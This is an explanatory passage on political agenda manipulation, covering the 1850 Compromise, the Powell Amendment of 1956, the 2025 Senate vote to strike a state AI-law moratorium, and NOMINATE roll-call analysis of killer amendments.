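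The disagreement is about voters' second choices, which nobody asked about in 1860. Tabarrok and Spector assume that slightly more than half of Lincoln's supporters ranked Douglas above Bell. If about a fifth of Lincoln's supporters had ranked Bell above Douglas instead, Bell would have beaten Douglas. If another 2% of all voters had also preferred Lincoln to Bell, there would have been a cycle. Tabarrok and Spector's estimates may well be better than Riker's, but neither set can prove whether the cycle existed.

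Mackie points out that Douglas would have won under five other voting rules, including the *Borda count*, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. On this view, the voters had a clear favourite, but he lost under the American system. Tabarrok goes further in *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), saying that the Borda count would have avoided the Civil War, though he calls the example "somewhat tongue in cheek".

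The Democratic split may not have given Lincoln the presidency. He won outright majorities in states with 169 electoral votes and needed only 152, so he would still have won if all his opponents' supporters had voted for one candidate. But a united party might have campaigned better and changed some of those votes.

Slavery divided the Democrats, but voting figures can't show whether anyone raised it for that purpose. Many northerners opposed its spread because they thought slavery wrong or didn't want to compete with slave labour, and they would have pressed the issue whether or not it helped the Whigs. An ambitious politician could share those motives and also see the political advantage.

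### What stories like these can establish

The cases show how a politician might try to win by adding an issue or an option. The separationists tried a series of proposals, dropped the ones that failed, and used their opponents' worries against them. They also took advantage of a mistake they could not have planned. Riker admitted that one anecdote could not establish a general rule, but he thought the patterns he suggested were worth looking for.

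Historians usually have to infer what people wanted, and therefore what would have happened without the manoeuvre. Dowding reports Mackie's objection that Riker's stories depend on both the manipulator and the historian knowing what people truly want, although Riker argued that votes do not reveal this. A historian who works backwards from a surprising result is also likely to find preferences that make the manoeuvre look decisive, even when absent members, new members or ordinary persuasion might explain the result equally well.

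Riker also chose cases because they ended in surprising victories. Suppose losers raise a new issue in a thousand debates, and fifty of them win for unrelated reasons. Someone who collects only the victories will have fifty apparent successes for a tactic that never worked. Critics complain that Riker's school searched nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only a dozen or so examples. Mackie examined them and argued that in each one the manipulation either didn't happen or is supported by very weak evidence. He accepts that politicians try to manipulate decisions, but thinks their colleagues are too experienced to fall for it. Dowding considers this Mackie's best argument, but criticises him for leaving out a well-documented case in which two scholars designed the agenda for a decision by their own flying club.

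Drew and colleagues defend the stories as teaching material. They argue that teachers naturally pick the clearest examples, and that an idea can be sound even if the facts of an example are wrong. They add that masters of heresthetics are rare, so statistics may never reveal a regular pattern. This is a fair defence of using the stories to teach technique, but if success is too rare to show up in statistics, most politicians who try to add an issue should expect to fail.

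Other scholars have applied the method outside Congress. *In Riker's Footsteps* cites McLean's work on Britain and Jack Nagel's study of market reforms in New Zealand. Epstein and Shvetsova studied Chief Justices of the US Supreme Court. They used a model to predict when a Chief Justice would try such manoeuvres, then checked the predictions against the private papers of two former justices, and concluded that Riker's ideas could support a general theory. Making the predictions first somewhat reduces the risk of choosing only the cases that fit.

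## Historical cases: winning by splitting or packaging bills

Splitting and packaging usually leave better evidence than adding an issue does, because a legislature that takes a package apart often votes on the pieces. The United States Senate did this in 1850 with a settlement of the dispute over slavery, and in 2025 with a budget bill containing a ban on state AI laws.

### The Compromise of 1850

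After the war with Mexico, Congress had to decide whether to allow slavery in the land the United States had taken. California had written a constitution that banned slavery and wanted to become a state at once. Texas, a slave state, claimed much of New Mexico and had old debts that it wanted the federal government to pay. Northerners wanted to end the slave trade in Washington, D.C., while southerners wanted a stronger law for recapturing people who had escaped from slavery.

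In January 1850 Senator Henry Clay of Kentucky, a Whig, proposed a settlement of all these questions. According to Waugh, in *The Compromise of 1850*, Clay meant to pass the parts one at a time, but Senator Henry Foote of Mississippi pressed him until he gave in. On 8 May Clay presented a single bill that dealt with California, Utah, New Mexico and Texas. People called it an "omnibus", after the large vehicle that carried diverse passengers, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The fugitive slave law and the slave trade in the capital stayed in separate bills. According to DeWitt and Schwartz, in *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America*, Stephen Douglas of Illinois, the Democrat who chaired the committee on territories, had warned Clay that combining the measures would unite their opponents.

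On 31 July the senators broke up the omnibus bill by amendment. They voted 33–22 to remove the provisions on New Mexico and 29–28 to remove those on Texas. A motion to restore New Mexico failed 25–28, and a 34–25 vote removed California, leaving only Utah in the bill.

The vote to remove California from the bill united senators with opposite aims. Senators from ten southern states, from Virginia to Texas, voted 18–1 for removal because they opposed admitting another free state. New England's senators voted 8–4 for removal, but none of them voted against admitting California two weeks later. They apparently wanted California without the concessions attached to it. Clay blamed an extraordinary cooperation between "Ultras" from both sections.

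Clay's omnibus bill united his opponents against a single package, and he had no way to stop them from amending it. The bill didn't reach a final vote, so senators never had to accept the whole package, though American Heritage attributes the bill's failure to that requirement.

Clay left to recover his health, and Douglas brought the measures back one by one. He began with Utah and Texas because southerners would have blocked California and New Mexico until Texas had a settlement it accepted. DeWitt and Schwartz report these Senate votes for three regions and the whole chamber. The Great Lakes states are Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin, and the South is the same ten states as above.

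| Bill | New England | Great Lakes | South | Whole Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah territory (last recorded vote) | 2–9 | 5–4 | 14–0 | 32–18 |
| Texas boundary and debt | 8–3 | 6–4 | 8–9 | 30–20 |
| California as a free state | 11–0 | 10–0 | 1–15 | 34–18 |
| New Mexico territory | 2–6 | 6–3 | 11–0 | 27–10 |
| Fugitive Slave Act | 0–7 | 0–3 | 17–0 | 27–12 |
| End of slave trade in the capital | 8–0 | 10–0 | 1–15 | 33–19 |

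New England and the South opposed each other on every bill except the Texas bill, which split the South almost evenly. Only four senators voted for all six bills. Ten more voted for some and missed the rest, so at most fourteen of about sixty senators were willing to let everything pass.

The Fugitive Slave Act passed with 27 votes because 21 senators didn't vote, including seven of the ten from the Great Lakes states. Douglas was in New York on business, though he announced his support. DeWitt and Schwartz think there were too many absences to be a coincidence. By staying away, a northern senator could help the Compromise of 1850 pass without having to defend a vote for its most hated part.

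### Why the parts could pass when the whole could not

DeWitt and Schwartz explain the result with three factions, any two of which make a majority. The table applies their argument to two of the measures. Swapping the compromisers' second and third choices would not change the result.

| Faction | Likes best | Second | Third | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | California only | Neither | Both | Fugitive law only |
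| Southern | Fugitive law only | Neither | Both | California only |
| Compromisers | Both | California only | Fugitive law only | Neither |

A package of both measures loses because the northern and southern factions would each rather have neither measure than both. In separate votes, northerners and compromisers pass California, and southerners and compromisers pass the fugitive law. Both measures therefore pass, although a majority would have rejected them as a package, as in the Anscombe paradox. The northerners can't do better by looking ahead and voting down California to spoil the settlement, because the other two factions would still pass the fugitive law, leaving the northerners with the outcome they like least.

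In this version Douglas defeated a majority by splitting the question. In DeWitt and Schwartz's milder version, "both" and "neither" swap places in the first two rows. Each side would accept the whole settlement if it had to, but would rather vote only for its own half and tell people at home that it had opposed the other. "Both" is now the Condorcet winner, and splitting the question only spared Douglas's colleagues an embarrassing vote.

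The recorded votes would be identical in both versions, so they can't show which is true. Other evidence shows why senators feared being seen to compromise. Fourteen of the fifteen northern state legislatures had instructed their members of Congress to ban slavery in the new territories. After a similar settlement in 1820, northern voters re-elected 25% of the House members who had compromised, compared with 43% of those who had voted to end slavery in Missouri.

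Clay had used Douglas's method himself in the earlier quarrel over Missouri. The House rejected a Senate package that admitted Maine as a free state and Missouri as a slave state, and banned slavery in most of the remaining western land. Clay, then Speaker, helped arrange separate votes. The House voted 90–87 to allow slavery in Missouri and 134–42 to accept the western ban. Only 53 members voted for both, while 116 voted for one and against the other.

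Splitting may not have been the only reason for Douglas's success in the summer of 1850. President Zachary Taylor, who opposed Clay's plan, died on 9 July, and his successor, Millard Fillmore, supported it. The change of president can't fully explain the success, since the omnibus collapsed three weeks after Taylor's death. It is harder to separate the effect of splitting from that of the new Texas bill, which gave Texas 33,333 more square miles than Clay's version and promised $10 million for its creditors. Some senators may have been voting for these better terms.

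The House also packaged bills. Horace Mann, an antislavery congressman from Massachusetts, wrote on 29 August that members were trying to attach New Mexico and Utah to the Texas bill, and he expected them to rebuild the omnibus by adding California next (letter transcribed in Civil War Notebook, *Congressman Horace Mann, August 29, 1850*, 2024). In the end the House joined only Texas and New Mexico. This "little omnibus" passed, although the larger one had failed, and the House approved the other bills separately.

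### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill whose main purpose was to extend President Trump's tax cuts. Party leaders allowed no separate vote on the moratorium, and the House passed the whole bill 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

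Putting the moratorium in this bill gave its supporters two advantages. Most Republicans badly wanted the bill's tax cuts, and the Senate could pass it by a simple majority under *reconciliation*, a procedure for budget bills that avoids the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. But the Senate's *Byrd rule* lets any senator object to a provision that has no real effect on the budget, and a ban on state regulation had little to do with federal spending. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore made compliance a condition of receiving federal money for internet infrastructure, as Duffy describes in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda*.

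Linking the moratorium to internet grants helped it qualify for the budget bill, but also gave senators who cared little about AI a reason to oppose it. According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators objected that the moratorium put the popular grants at risk, and others thought their states already had valuable AI laws.

Microsoft, Meta and the White House's technology advisers supported the moratorium (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). Republicans usually favour light regulation, so these supporters could expect their help, but other concerns divided the party. Dissenting Republicans cited, among other things, deepfake videos, jobs and states' rights (The Markup, 2025). Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general (Inside Privacy). Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed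 to Congress (PBS).

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws that protected children and privacy. Her state, the home of country music, also had a law against using AI to imitate artists' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain laws. The exemptions included laws on children's online safety and artists' rights in their own likenesses, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the compromise would do "nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the moratorium.

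The Senate voted 99–1 to delete the AI moratorium in the early hours of 1 July, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* confirms. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, so Cruz must have voted to delete his own provision. Once the compromise had failed and defeat was certain, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to go on record for it. The vote shows that the moratorium couldn't survive alone, but it doesn't show how many senators had wanted it a week earlier.

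Blackburn and Cantwell split the package, and their allies drew attention to new standards for judging one part of it. It is less clear whether they changed anyone's preferences. Blackburn seems to have cared about children and musicians all along, but other senators may have learned from the governors and parents what the moratorium would do.

### Attempts to revive it

In November 2025, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), Republicans were again promoting a block on state enforcement. They wanted to add it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, but they failed to get it into the final text.

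Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also renewed the link with broadband by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal programme for building internet networks. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) points out that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

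The next major attempt in Congress had support from both parties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This draft too was a package, as it would also extend until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). By late September Congress looked unlikely to pass any major AI law before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

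The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States would remain free to protect minors and to regulate the businesses that use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed going further by letting any state law stand if it protects people more than federal law does.

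At the end of November 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law overriding the states' AI rules, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. Supporters of a national standard had first tried to put a ban on those rules in an unrelated bill. They then moved to a bill about AI, which included many of the exemptions their opponents had asked for.

### Bargains and riders

The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill 51–50 a few hours after deleting the moratorium. This is unusually good evidence that the moratorium, which couldn't pass on its own, wasn't needed to pass the bill.

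The legal scholar Michael Gilbert uses this difference in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) to distinguish log-rolling from "riding". In a log-roll, such as the library committee's deal over the children's room and the music archive, neither measure can pass alone. A *rider* is an unpopular measure attached to a bill that would have passed anyway. Its sponsors give the other members nothing in return for their votes, because those members could have passed the bill without the rider.

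The 1977 Agriculture Act was an ordinary bargain that combined farm subsidies, which rural members wanted, with food stamps, which urban members wanted. DeWitt and Schwartz call it a classic vote trade, though its managers needed considerable skill to stop conservative rural members from separating the two programs. Nobody had to hide either program, because each group backed the other's in exchange for support for its own.

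When legislators understand and accept a trade, it is a compromise rather than a trick on them, but it can still harm people who have no vote on it. DeWitt and Schwartz describe many later bargains in Congress as extremely wasteful despite having unanimous support. Every member got a project, and taxpayers everywhere paid for all the projects.

Members can also know about a rider and be unable to remove it. Greene complained that she hadn't noticed the moratorium, and better information would have helped her. But without a separate vote on the moratorium, a House Republican who had noticed it and disliked it still had to choose between accepting it and voting against the tax cuts.

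### Who gains from omnibus bills

In *Hitching a Ride* (2001), the political scientist Glen Krutz describes a typical omnibus bill in Congress as a widely supported core with attachments that might not have passed alone. He found that such packages help Congress get around deadlock and make it harder for presidents to veto the parts they dislike. The likely winners are therefore the party leaders, who decide what to attach, and the sponsors of the attachments, who may be ordinary members.

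Measuring how much legislation passes unexamined is harder. In December 2020 congressional leaders released a 5,593-page spending and pandemic relief bill, and both chambers passed it the same day, before anyone could have read it all. But committees had worked on many of its parts for months, so the page count overstates how much was new to everyone.

A separate bill can escape scrutiny too. The Fugitive Slave Act had its own vote in 1850, but DeWitt and Schwartz report that Congress hardly debated it. It became the most divisive part of the settlement. Northerners resisted the recapture of people who had escaped, sometimes violently, and the law prompted Harriet Beecher Stowe to write *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which turned many more readers against slavery.

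### Rules against packaging

Most American state constitutions have a *single-subject rule*, which limits each bill to one subject and lets courts strike down laws that break it. Many states apply a similar rule to proposals that citizens put on the ballot. The federal Constitution has no such rule.

It is hard to decide what counts as one subject. "Roads" is a subject, but so is "transport", and a drafter could defend a very mixed bill as about "the economy". John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen tested how judges use this freedom in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), a study of appeal court rulings on ballot proposals in five states. Where courts enforced the rule strictly, judges upheld 83% of proposals when their party ties suggested they agreed with the policy, and 42% when those ties suggested they disagreed. Where courts enforced it loosely, party made little difference.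 Strict enforcement may stop some packages, but it also gives judges a way to block policies they dislike.

A *germaneness rule* requires amendments to concern the same subject as the bill. The House of Representatives has had one since 1789, and it can keep out some killer amendments as well as riders. But it applies only to amendments, so a committee can still write a bill that mixes subjects. The majority can also vote to set the rule aside. The Senate has no general germaneness rule, although it restricts amendments in particular situations.

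The Byrd rule is stricter because waiving it takes 60 votes, and it has kept many policies out of budget bills. In 2025, however, it led the moratorium's supporters to add broadband money, which made the package larger.

Letting members demand separate votes is the most direct protection against bundling. House members had to accept or reject the whole budget bill, and the moratorium passed. Senators may propose almost unlimited amendments to such a bill, so they could reject the moratorium without giving up the tax cuts, and they voted it down 99–1. The comparison isn't perfect, because opponents had several more weeks to organise before the Senate voted, but both chambers were considering versions of the same bill.

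The right to a separate vote can also break up honest bargains like the 1977 Agriculture Act. The usual remedy is to let leaders forbid amendments once the two sides have agreed, the same power that protected the moratorium in the House.

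## The Powell Amendment of 1956: one disputed case

In July 1956 the US House of Representatives attached a ban on segregation to a bill for building schools and then defeated the bill. Riker thought the episode showed how adding a second issue can defeat a proposal that most legislators want. Scholars have reanalysed it many times and still disagree, mainly because the House never took a final vote on the bill without the amendment.

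### The bill and its defeat

The bill would have provided $1.6 billion to build 300,000 classrooms over four years, according to Time magazine. Two years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court had ruled against segregated public schools, but segregation continued throughout the South. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat who represented Harlem, moved to deny the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions.

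On 5 July the House adopted Powell's amendment 225–192. It then rejected the amended bill 194–224. Time's report attributed the defeat to the split over race between northern and southern Democrats, and to conservative Republicans' opposition to any federal aid for schools.

These totals show that some members voted for the amendment and then against the bill that contained it. The House has 435 seats, and 225 votes for the amendment plus 224 against the bill make 449, so at least 14 members must have done both. If the same 418 members had voted on the plain bill, it would have needed 210 votes to pass, 16 more than the amended bill received. The amendment therefore killed the bill only if at least 16 of the members who rejected the amended bill would have supported the plain one.

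### What Powell wanted

Powell was not trying to kill the bill. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill*, he had been attaching such conditions to spending bills for ten years because the Senate kept blocking civil rights laws. He attached the first in 1946 to a school lunch funding bill that became law. That condition accepted that schools were segregated but required matching funds for Black and white students. In 1955 he vowed to add a condition to every education bill, and he consulted the civil rights organisation NAACP on stronger wording that would cut off funding to schools that stayed segregated.

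Many members agreed with Powell in principle but thought the amendment would make the bill very unlikely to pass. He answered them on the House floor in June 1956, urging northern Democrats not to let their southern colleagues block the bill and arguing that Congress had the authority to set such conditions. If Congress did nothing, he said, the world would see the United States as "a nation of pretense and preachments but not practices".

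William Dawson of Chicago, another of the few Black members of Congress, opposed the amendment because he expected it to reduce support for the bill. After the bill was defeated, he said the result had "vindicated my judgement". Dawson reasoned as a sophisticated voter does, from the final outcome back to the amendment. Powell may have disagreed with him about tactics, or he may have thought that a bill paying for segregated schools was not worth saving. In the second case, his vote for the amendment was not a mistake by his own standards.

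### Riker's two accounts

Riker's explanation requires three groups, any two of which could outvote the third. The table reconstructs how each group must have ranked the outcomes for his explanation to be correct.

| Group | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern supporters of school aid | Amended bill | Plain bill | Status quo |
| Southern supporters of school aid | Plain bill | Status quo | Amended bill |
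| Opponents of school aid, mostly Republicans | Status quo | Amended bill | Plain bill |

The three rankings are the same as those of Gil, Farah and Hana in the road plans example. They produce the cycle that a killer amendment needs, in which the plain bill beats the status quo, the amended bill beats the plain bill, and the status quo beats the amended bill.

Mackie distinguishes two versions of Riker's account. In the earlier one, Riker offered two possibilities. The cycle may have been natural, meaning that members really did hold rankings like these. Alternatively, the opponents of aid may have voted strategically, preferring the plain bill to the amended one, perhaps because they disliked federal interference even more than federal spending, but voting for the amendment to make the bill unacceptable to southerners. In that case, the plain bill would have been the Condorcet winner, and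 there would have been no cycle until the opponents misrepresented their preferences.

In his later version, Riker dropped the natural cycle and revised both the claim about strategic voting and his estimates of how many members held each ranking. He also had to explain why northern supporters of aid had not defended themselves by voting against the amendment. If 17 of its 225 supporters had done so, it would have failed 208–209. Riker answered that these legislators could not safely ignore the preferences of voters in their districts, which he considered irrational.

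Either version requires the plain bill to have had a majority, which the roll calls cannot confirm. A southern Democrat who wanted federal money for schools, but not on Powell's terms, would have voted against the amendment and then against the amended bill. So would a southern Democrat who wanted no federal money at all. The roll calls also don't distinguish a Republican who sincerely opposed segregated schools from one who backed the amendment only to defeat the bill, since both would have voted for the amendment and then against the bill.

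### The vote that never took place

Critics have focused on the southern Democrats. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers re-estimated members' preferences in 1990 and proposed a third version of events, which Mackie later developed. John Gilmour titled his 2001 article *The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary*. Finocchiaro and Jenkins explain that these scholars used different methods but all doubted Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats had supported the bill before Powell offered his amendment. If most had not, the bill may have lacked a majority even without the amendment.

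Other votes on the same day are a poor substitute for the missing one. After adopting the amendment, the House voted 158–262 against replacing the bill with the Eisenhower administration's own school programme, according to *84th Congress > House > Vote 123* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. That majority may have included members who disliked the bill, since opponents of all school aid had reason to reject the President's version too. The vote also raises the possibility that some of the Republicans who voted against the bill wanted federal aid, but in the form the President had proposed.

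In 2003 Lawrence Evans and three colleagues reported much more direct evidence in *The House Whip Process and Party Theories of Congress*. Before an important vote in Congress, a party's *whip* asks its members how they expect to vote, so that leaders know whether they will win. The researchers found the Democrats' private count for the school construction bill. The whip's office had asked members about a vote on the bill itself, without Powell's amendment, and had listed a substantial number of southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes". The researchers judged that this was enough support for the unamended bill to pass easily. They concluded that there had been a cycle and that Powell's amendment had killed the bill.

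The surviving papers from this period are unusually good. Evans (2012), in *Archival Sources*, traces the Democratic counts for 1955–61 to the papers of Carl Albert, an Oklahoma congressman. Evans judges these records nearly comprehensive, so missing files are not the main worry.

It is harder to know how far to trust the answers. A southerner who expected Powell's amendment to pass could promise party leaders his vote for the plain bill without much risk of having to cast it. Members "leaning yes" had not committed themselves, and constituents who hated federal involvement in schools might have changed some minds before a public vote. Republican positions are less certain still, because Evans's collection has no Republican counts from before 1975. The estimate that the plain bill would have passed therefore combines what Democrats told their own leaders with an inference about what Republicans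 would have done. But the whip's office asked Democrats about the plain bill in the year of the vote, so their answers are more direct evidence than any reconstruction from later votes.

### What happened in 1957 and 1960

School construction bills soon returned to the House, once without an anti-segregation amendment and once with one.

| Year | Anti-segregation amendment | Result for the bill in the House |
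|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Adopted, 225–192 | Amended bill defeated, 194–224 |
| 1957 | Defeated | Plain bill defeated, 203–208 |
| 1960 | Adopted, 218–181 | Amended bill passed, 206–189 |

In 1957 the House first defeated an anti-segregation amendment, according to *1957 1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, a chronology in the papers of Clarence Mitchell, the NAACP's Washington lobbyist. Opponents then moved to strike out the enacting clause, the opening words that give a bill legal force. Their motion passed 208–203 and killed the bill.

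Mackie thinks the vote on the 1957 amendment refutes the later version of Riker's account. The same legislators who had not voted strategically against desegregation in 1956 did vote that way a year later. If their constituents had left them no choice in 1956, he argues, the same should have been true in 1957.

This is a strong objection to the claim that these members could not vote strategically, but a weaker one to the claim that doing so was politically risky. The 1956 vote came four months before a general election, while in 1957 the next election was more than a year away. The members also had a better excuse in 1957, because they could remind constituents that the last school bill had failed after the House adopted such an amendment. That was much more convincing than a prediction that this might happen.

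The defeat of the 1957 bill is a separate problem for Riker. Once the amendment was out of the way, northern and southern supporters of school aid should have been able to pass the plain bill together. They lost, but three votes the other way would have saved it. An election had also changed the House since 1956, and a year of conflict over *Brown* may have made southerners more suspicious of federal money. The vote is a good reason to doubt that the plain bill had a large majority in 1956, but it cannot prove that the bill had no majority.

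By 1960 a ban on segregation was no longer enough to defeat a school bill. Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136* records that on 26 May the House adopted another Powell amendment, which required schools built with the money to admit students of every race and religion. The amended bill then passed. The Democrats had gained nearly fifty seats in the 1958 elections, mostly outside the South, so supporters of aid depended less on southern votes. Whether a second issue defeats a bill can therefore depend on the membership of the House.

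### Why a member might vote sincerely and lose

Besides pointing to irrational constituents, Riker offered another explanation with Denzau and Shepsle. In *Farquharson and Fenno*, Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) tried to explain why some legislators apparently voted strategically on Powell's amendment while others, who were just as able to, did not. They argued that a vote in the House helps decide what becomes law but also shows constituents where the member stands, and constituents may reward or punish that stand whatever happens to the bill. Members therefore act on their beliefs about opinion both in the House and in their districts, so two members who want the same law can reasonably vote in opposite ways.

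In a simplified version of the calculation, a northern Democrat values the school bill at 100 points and expects to lose 5 points' worth of trust at home if he votes against desegregation. He should vote against the amendment only if there is more than a 5% chance that his vote will save the bill. For that to happen, he must cast the deciding vote on the amendment, and the unamended bill must then pass.

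The amendment passed by 33 votes, so no single member could have stopped it. Each of 17 northerners might have been willing to switch if, and only if, the other 16 were certain to switch too. All 17 could therefore have voted sincerely and rationally and still regretted the result.

The calculation also makes these votes harder to use as evidence. A northerner who doubted that the plain bill could pass had little to gain from a strategic vote, and might as well have pleased his constituents. We would therefore expect sincere voting in 1956 whether Riker was right about pressure from the districts or his critics were right that the bill was already doomed.

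Finocchiaro and Jenkins also emphasise pressure from constituents, which they describe as a matter of trust. Drawing on earlier work by Jenkins and Michael Munger, they expect members to give in to this pressure when an issue is prominent enough for constituents to be watching, simple enough for them to judge instinctively, and divisive enough to split the majority party. Race met all three conditions in the 1950s. Someone in Harlem or Detroit could immediately grasp what it meant to vote against desegregated schools, but would need some knowledge of procedure to see why a supporter of desegregation might do it. Before Finocchiaro and Jenkins conducted their own search, scholars had put forward five candidates for successful killer amendments in congressional history, and all five concerned race.

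### Looking for the killer amendment in voting patterns

Since the decisive vote is missing, some researchers have looked for traces of a killer amendment in the votes that did take place. Finocchiaro and Jenkins used NOMINATE, a method that maps legislators by their voting records, placing members who usually vote alike close together. In this period, one of the map's two dimensions mostly reflected the division between left and right, and the other reflected civil rights.

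They made three comparisons between the amendment and the final vote:

- Only the second dimension explained votes on the amendment, while both dimensions explained votes on the bill. This is the pattern one would expect if Powell had added a new issue to an existing dispute.
- The map predicted the final vote more accurately. NOMINATE assumes that everyone votes sincerely, so it should make more mistakes at the amendment stage if some members are voting strategically there.
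- The line that best separated supporters from opponents turned by about 30 degrees between the two votes, which means that the coalitions changed.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins found 26 bills that were amended and then defeated between 1953 and 2004, and the Powell Amendment was the only one they rated a "likely" killer amendment on such tests. The result is good evidence that race rearranged the coalitions, but it is not evidence that the unamended bill had a majority, because a bill that was going to fail anyway could have produced the same pattern. For that, Finocchiaro and Jenkins rely on the whip count.

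Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, asked instead whether members, when they voted on the amendment, believed that passing it would kill the bill. A member who did would have treated a vote for the amendment as a vote for no federal school aid. On a map of the possible outcomes, "the amendment passes" should then have the same position as "the bill fails". Clinton and Meirowitz estimated the two positions from 173,598 individual votes by 583 legislators, allowing northern Democrats, southern Democrats and Republicans to see the outcomes differently.

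The positions were clearly different for both groups of Democrats. For Republicans they were closer, and almost the same on civil rights, but still distinct. A model that forced the positions to be the same also fitted the votes much worse than one that did not. Clinton and Meirowitz found no strong evidence that members expected the amendment to sink the bill.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the warnings Powell received beforehand from Dawson and others. The conflict might come from weaknesses in the estimates. The estimates are imprecise for Democrats, possibly because members within each group expected different things, and they assume that nobody's preferences changed between 1955 and 1960, even though civil rights became steadily more important in those years. Clinton and Meirowitz presented the case to illustrate their method, not to refute earlier work. Their test also concerns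 what members expected, and an amendment can kill a bill that everyone expected to survive. The result therefore weakens the claim of a deliberate plot more than the claim that the amendment changed the outcome.

### Where the balance lies

The amendment probably defeated a bill that would otherwise have passed the House. The main reason to think so is the whip count, the only evidence of how southern Democrats intended to vote on the unamended bill in 1956. The narrow defeat of the 1957 bill suggests otherwise, but a different House voted on it. A detailed Republican count from 1956, or signs that southern Democrats had misled their whip, could reverse this judgement.

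Riker's claim that the opponents of school aid created the cycle deliberately has less support. A Republican who disliked both segregation and federal spending would have voted for the amendment and against the bill without any scheme, and holding both views was not unusual in 1956. Some Republicans may well have seen the opportunity, as Clinton and Meirowitz's estimates faintly suggest, but nobody has shown that enough of them voted against their real preferences to pass the amendment. The opponents also didn't have to invent the issue, since Powell brought it to the floor because he wanted desegregated schools, and they only had to vote with him.

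## Voting records: how often added issues change results

Political scientists have searched the records of Congress for killer amendments and found very few. One study of 76 suspected killer amendments found none that had defeated a bill. Another, covering half a century of votes in the House, found at most five likely cases, including the Powell Amendment. Both studies relied on NOMINATE, Poole and Rosenthal's method of mapping legislators by their votes.

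### From votes to a map

NOMINATE gives every legislator an ideal point. It also gives every roll call two points, one for the outcome if the motion passes and one for the outcome if it fails. A legislator will probably vote for the nearer outcome, and is equally likely to vote either way if both are equally near. Nobody can observe these positions directly, so a computer starts with rough guesses and adjusts them until the votes that legislators actually cast become as probable as possible. It looks for the positions that give the highest value of

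L = the product, over all legislators and all roll calls, of the probability of the vote each legislator cast.

Voteview's *About the project* compares the resulting map of voting records to a road map. The calculation doesn't use the content of the bills, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each dimension represents.

An invented example shows why one dimension is sometimes too few.

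| Member | Minimum wage | Pensions | Hospitals | Anti-lynching law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Southern Democrat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moderate Republican | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conservative Republican | No | No | No | Yes |

If the members are placed on a line in the order of the table, a single cut across the line separates the yes votes from the no votes in each of the first three votes. On the anti-lynching vote, no single cut separates the southern Democrat from the other three, so a one-dimensional map must get at least one member's vote wrong. If the map has a second dimension and the southern Democrat sits lower on it than the others, a line beneath the other three divides that vote correctly. In *NOMINATE and American Political History*, Everson, Valelly and Wiseman give the real example of southern Democrats in the New Deal era,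 who supported liberal economic policies but opposed laws against lynching.

A *cutting line* divides expected yes votes from expected no votes. Its angle shows which dimension mattered. On the usual map, where the first dimension runs from left to right, a vertical cutting line means only the first dimension divided the members, and a horizontal one means only the second did. The cutting line turned about 30 degrees between the two Powell votes.

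Over the history of Congress, one dimension correctly predicts about 83% of individual votes, and adding a second raises this only to about 85%. Everson and colleagues report that modeling congressional votes has required more than two dimensions only once, for a short period before the Civil War. In 2017 Poole found that a one-dimensional model had fitted best since 1987. A killer amendment normally needs a second dimension, so these results suggest that herestheticians have few opportunities in the modern Congress.

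NOMINATE results don't prove that members of Congress care about only one thing, because the method can map only the votes that take place. Leaders who keep divisive issues off the floor make a legislature look more one-dimensional than its members are. The method also leaves out roll calls on which the minority is smaller than 2.5%. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium in 2025 therefore has no effect on the map, although the moratorium had divided Republicans for weeks.

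### Seventy-six alleged killers

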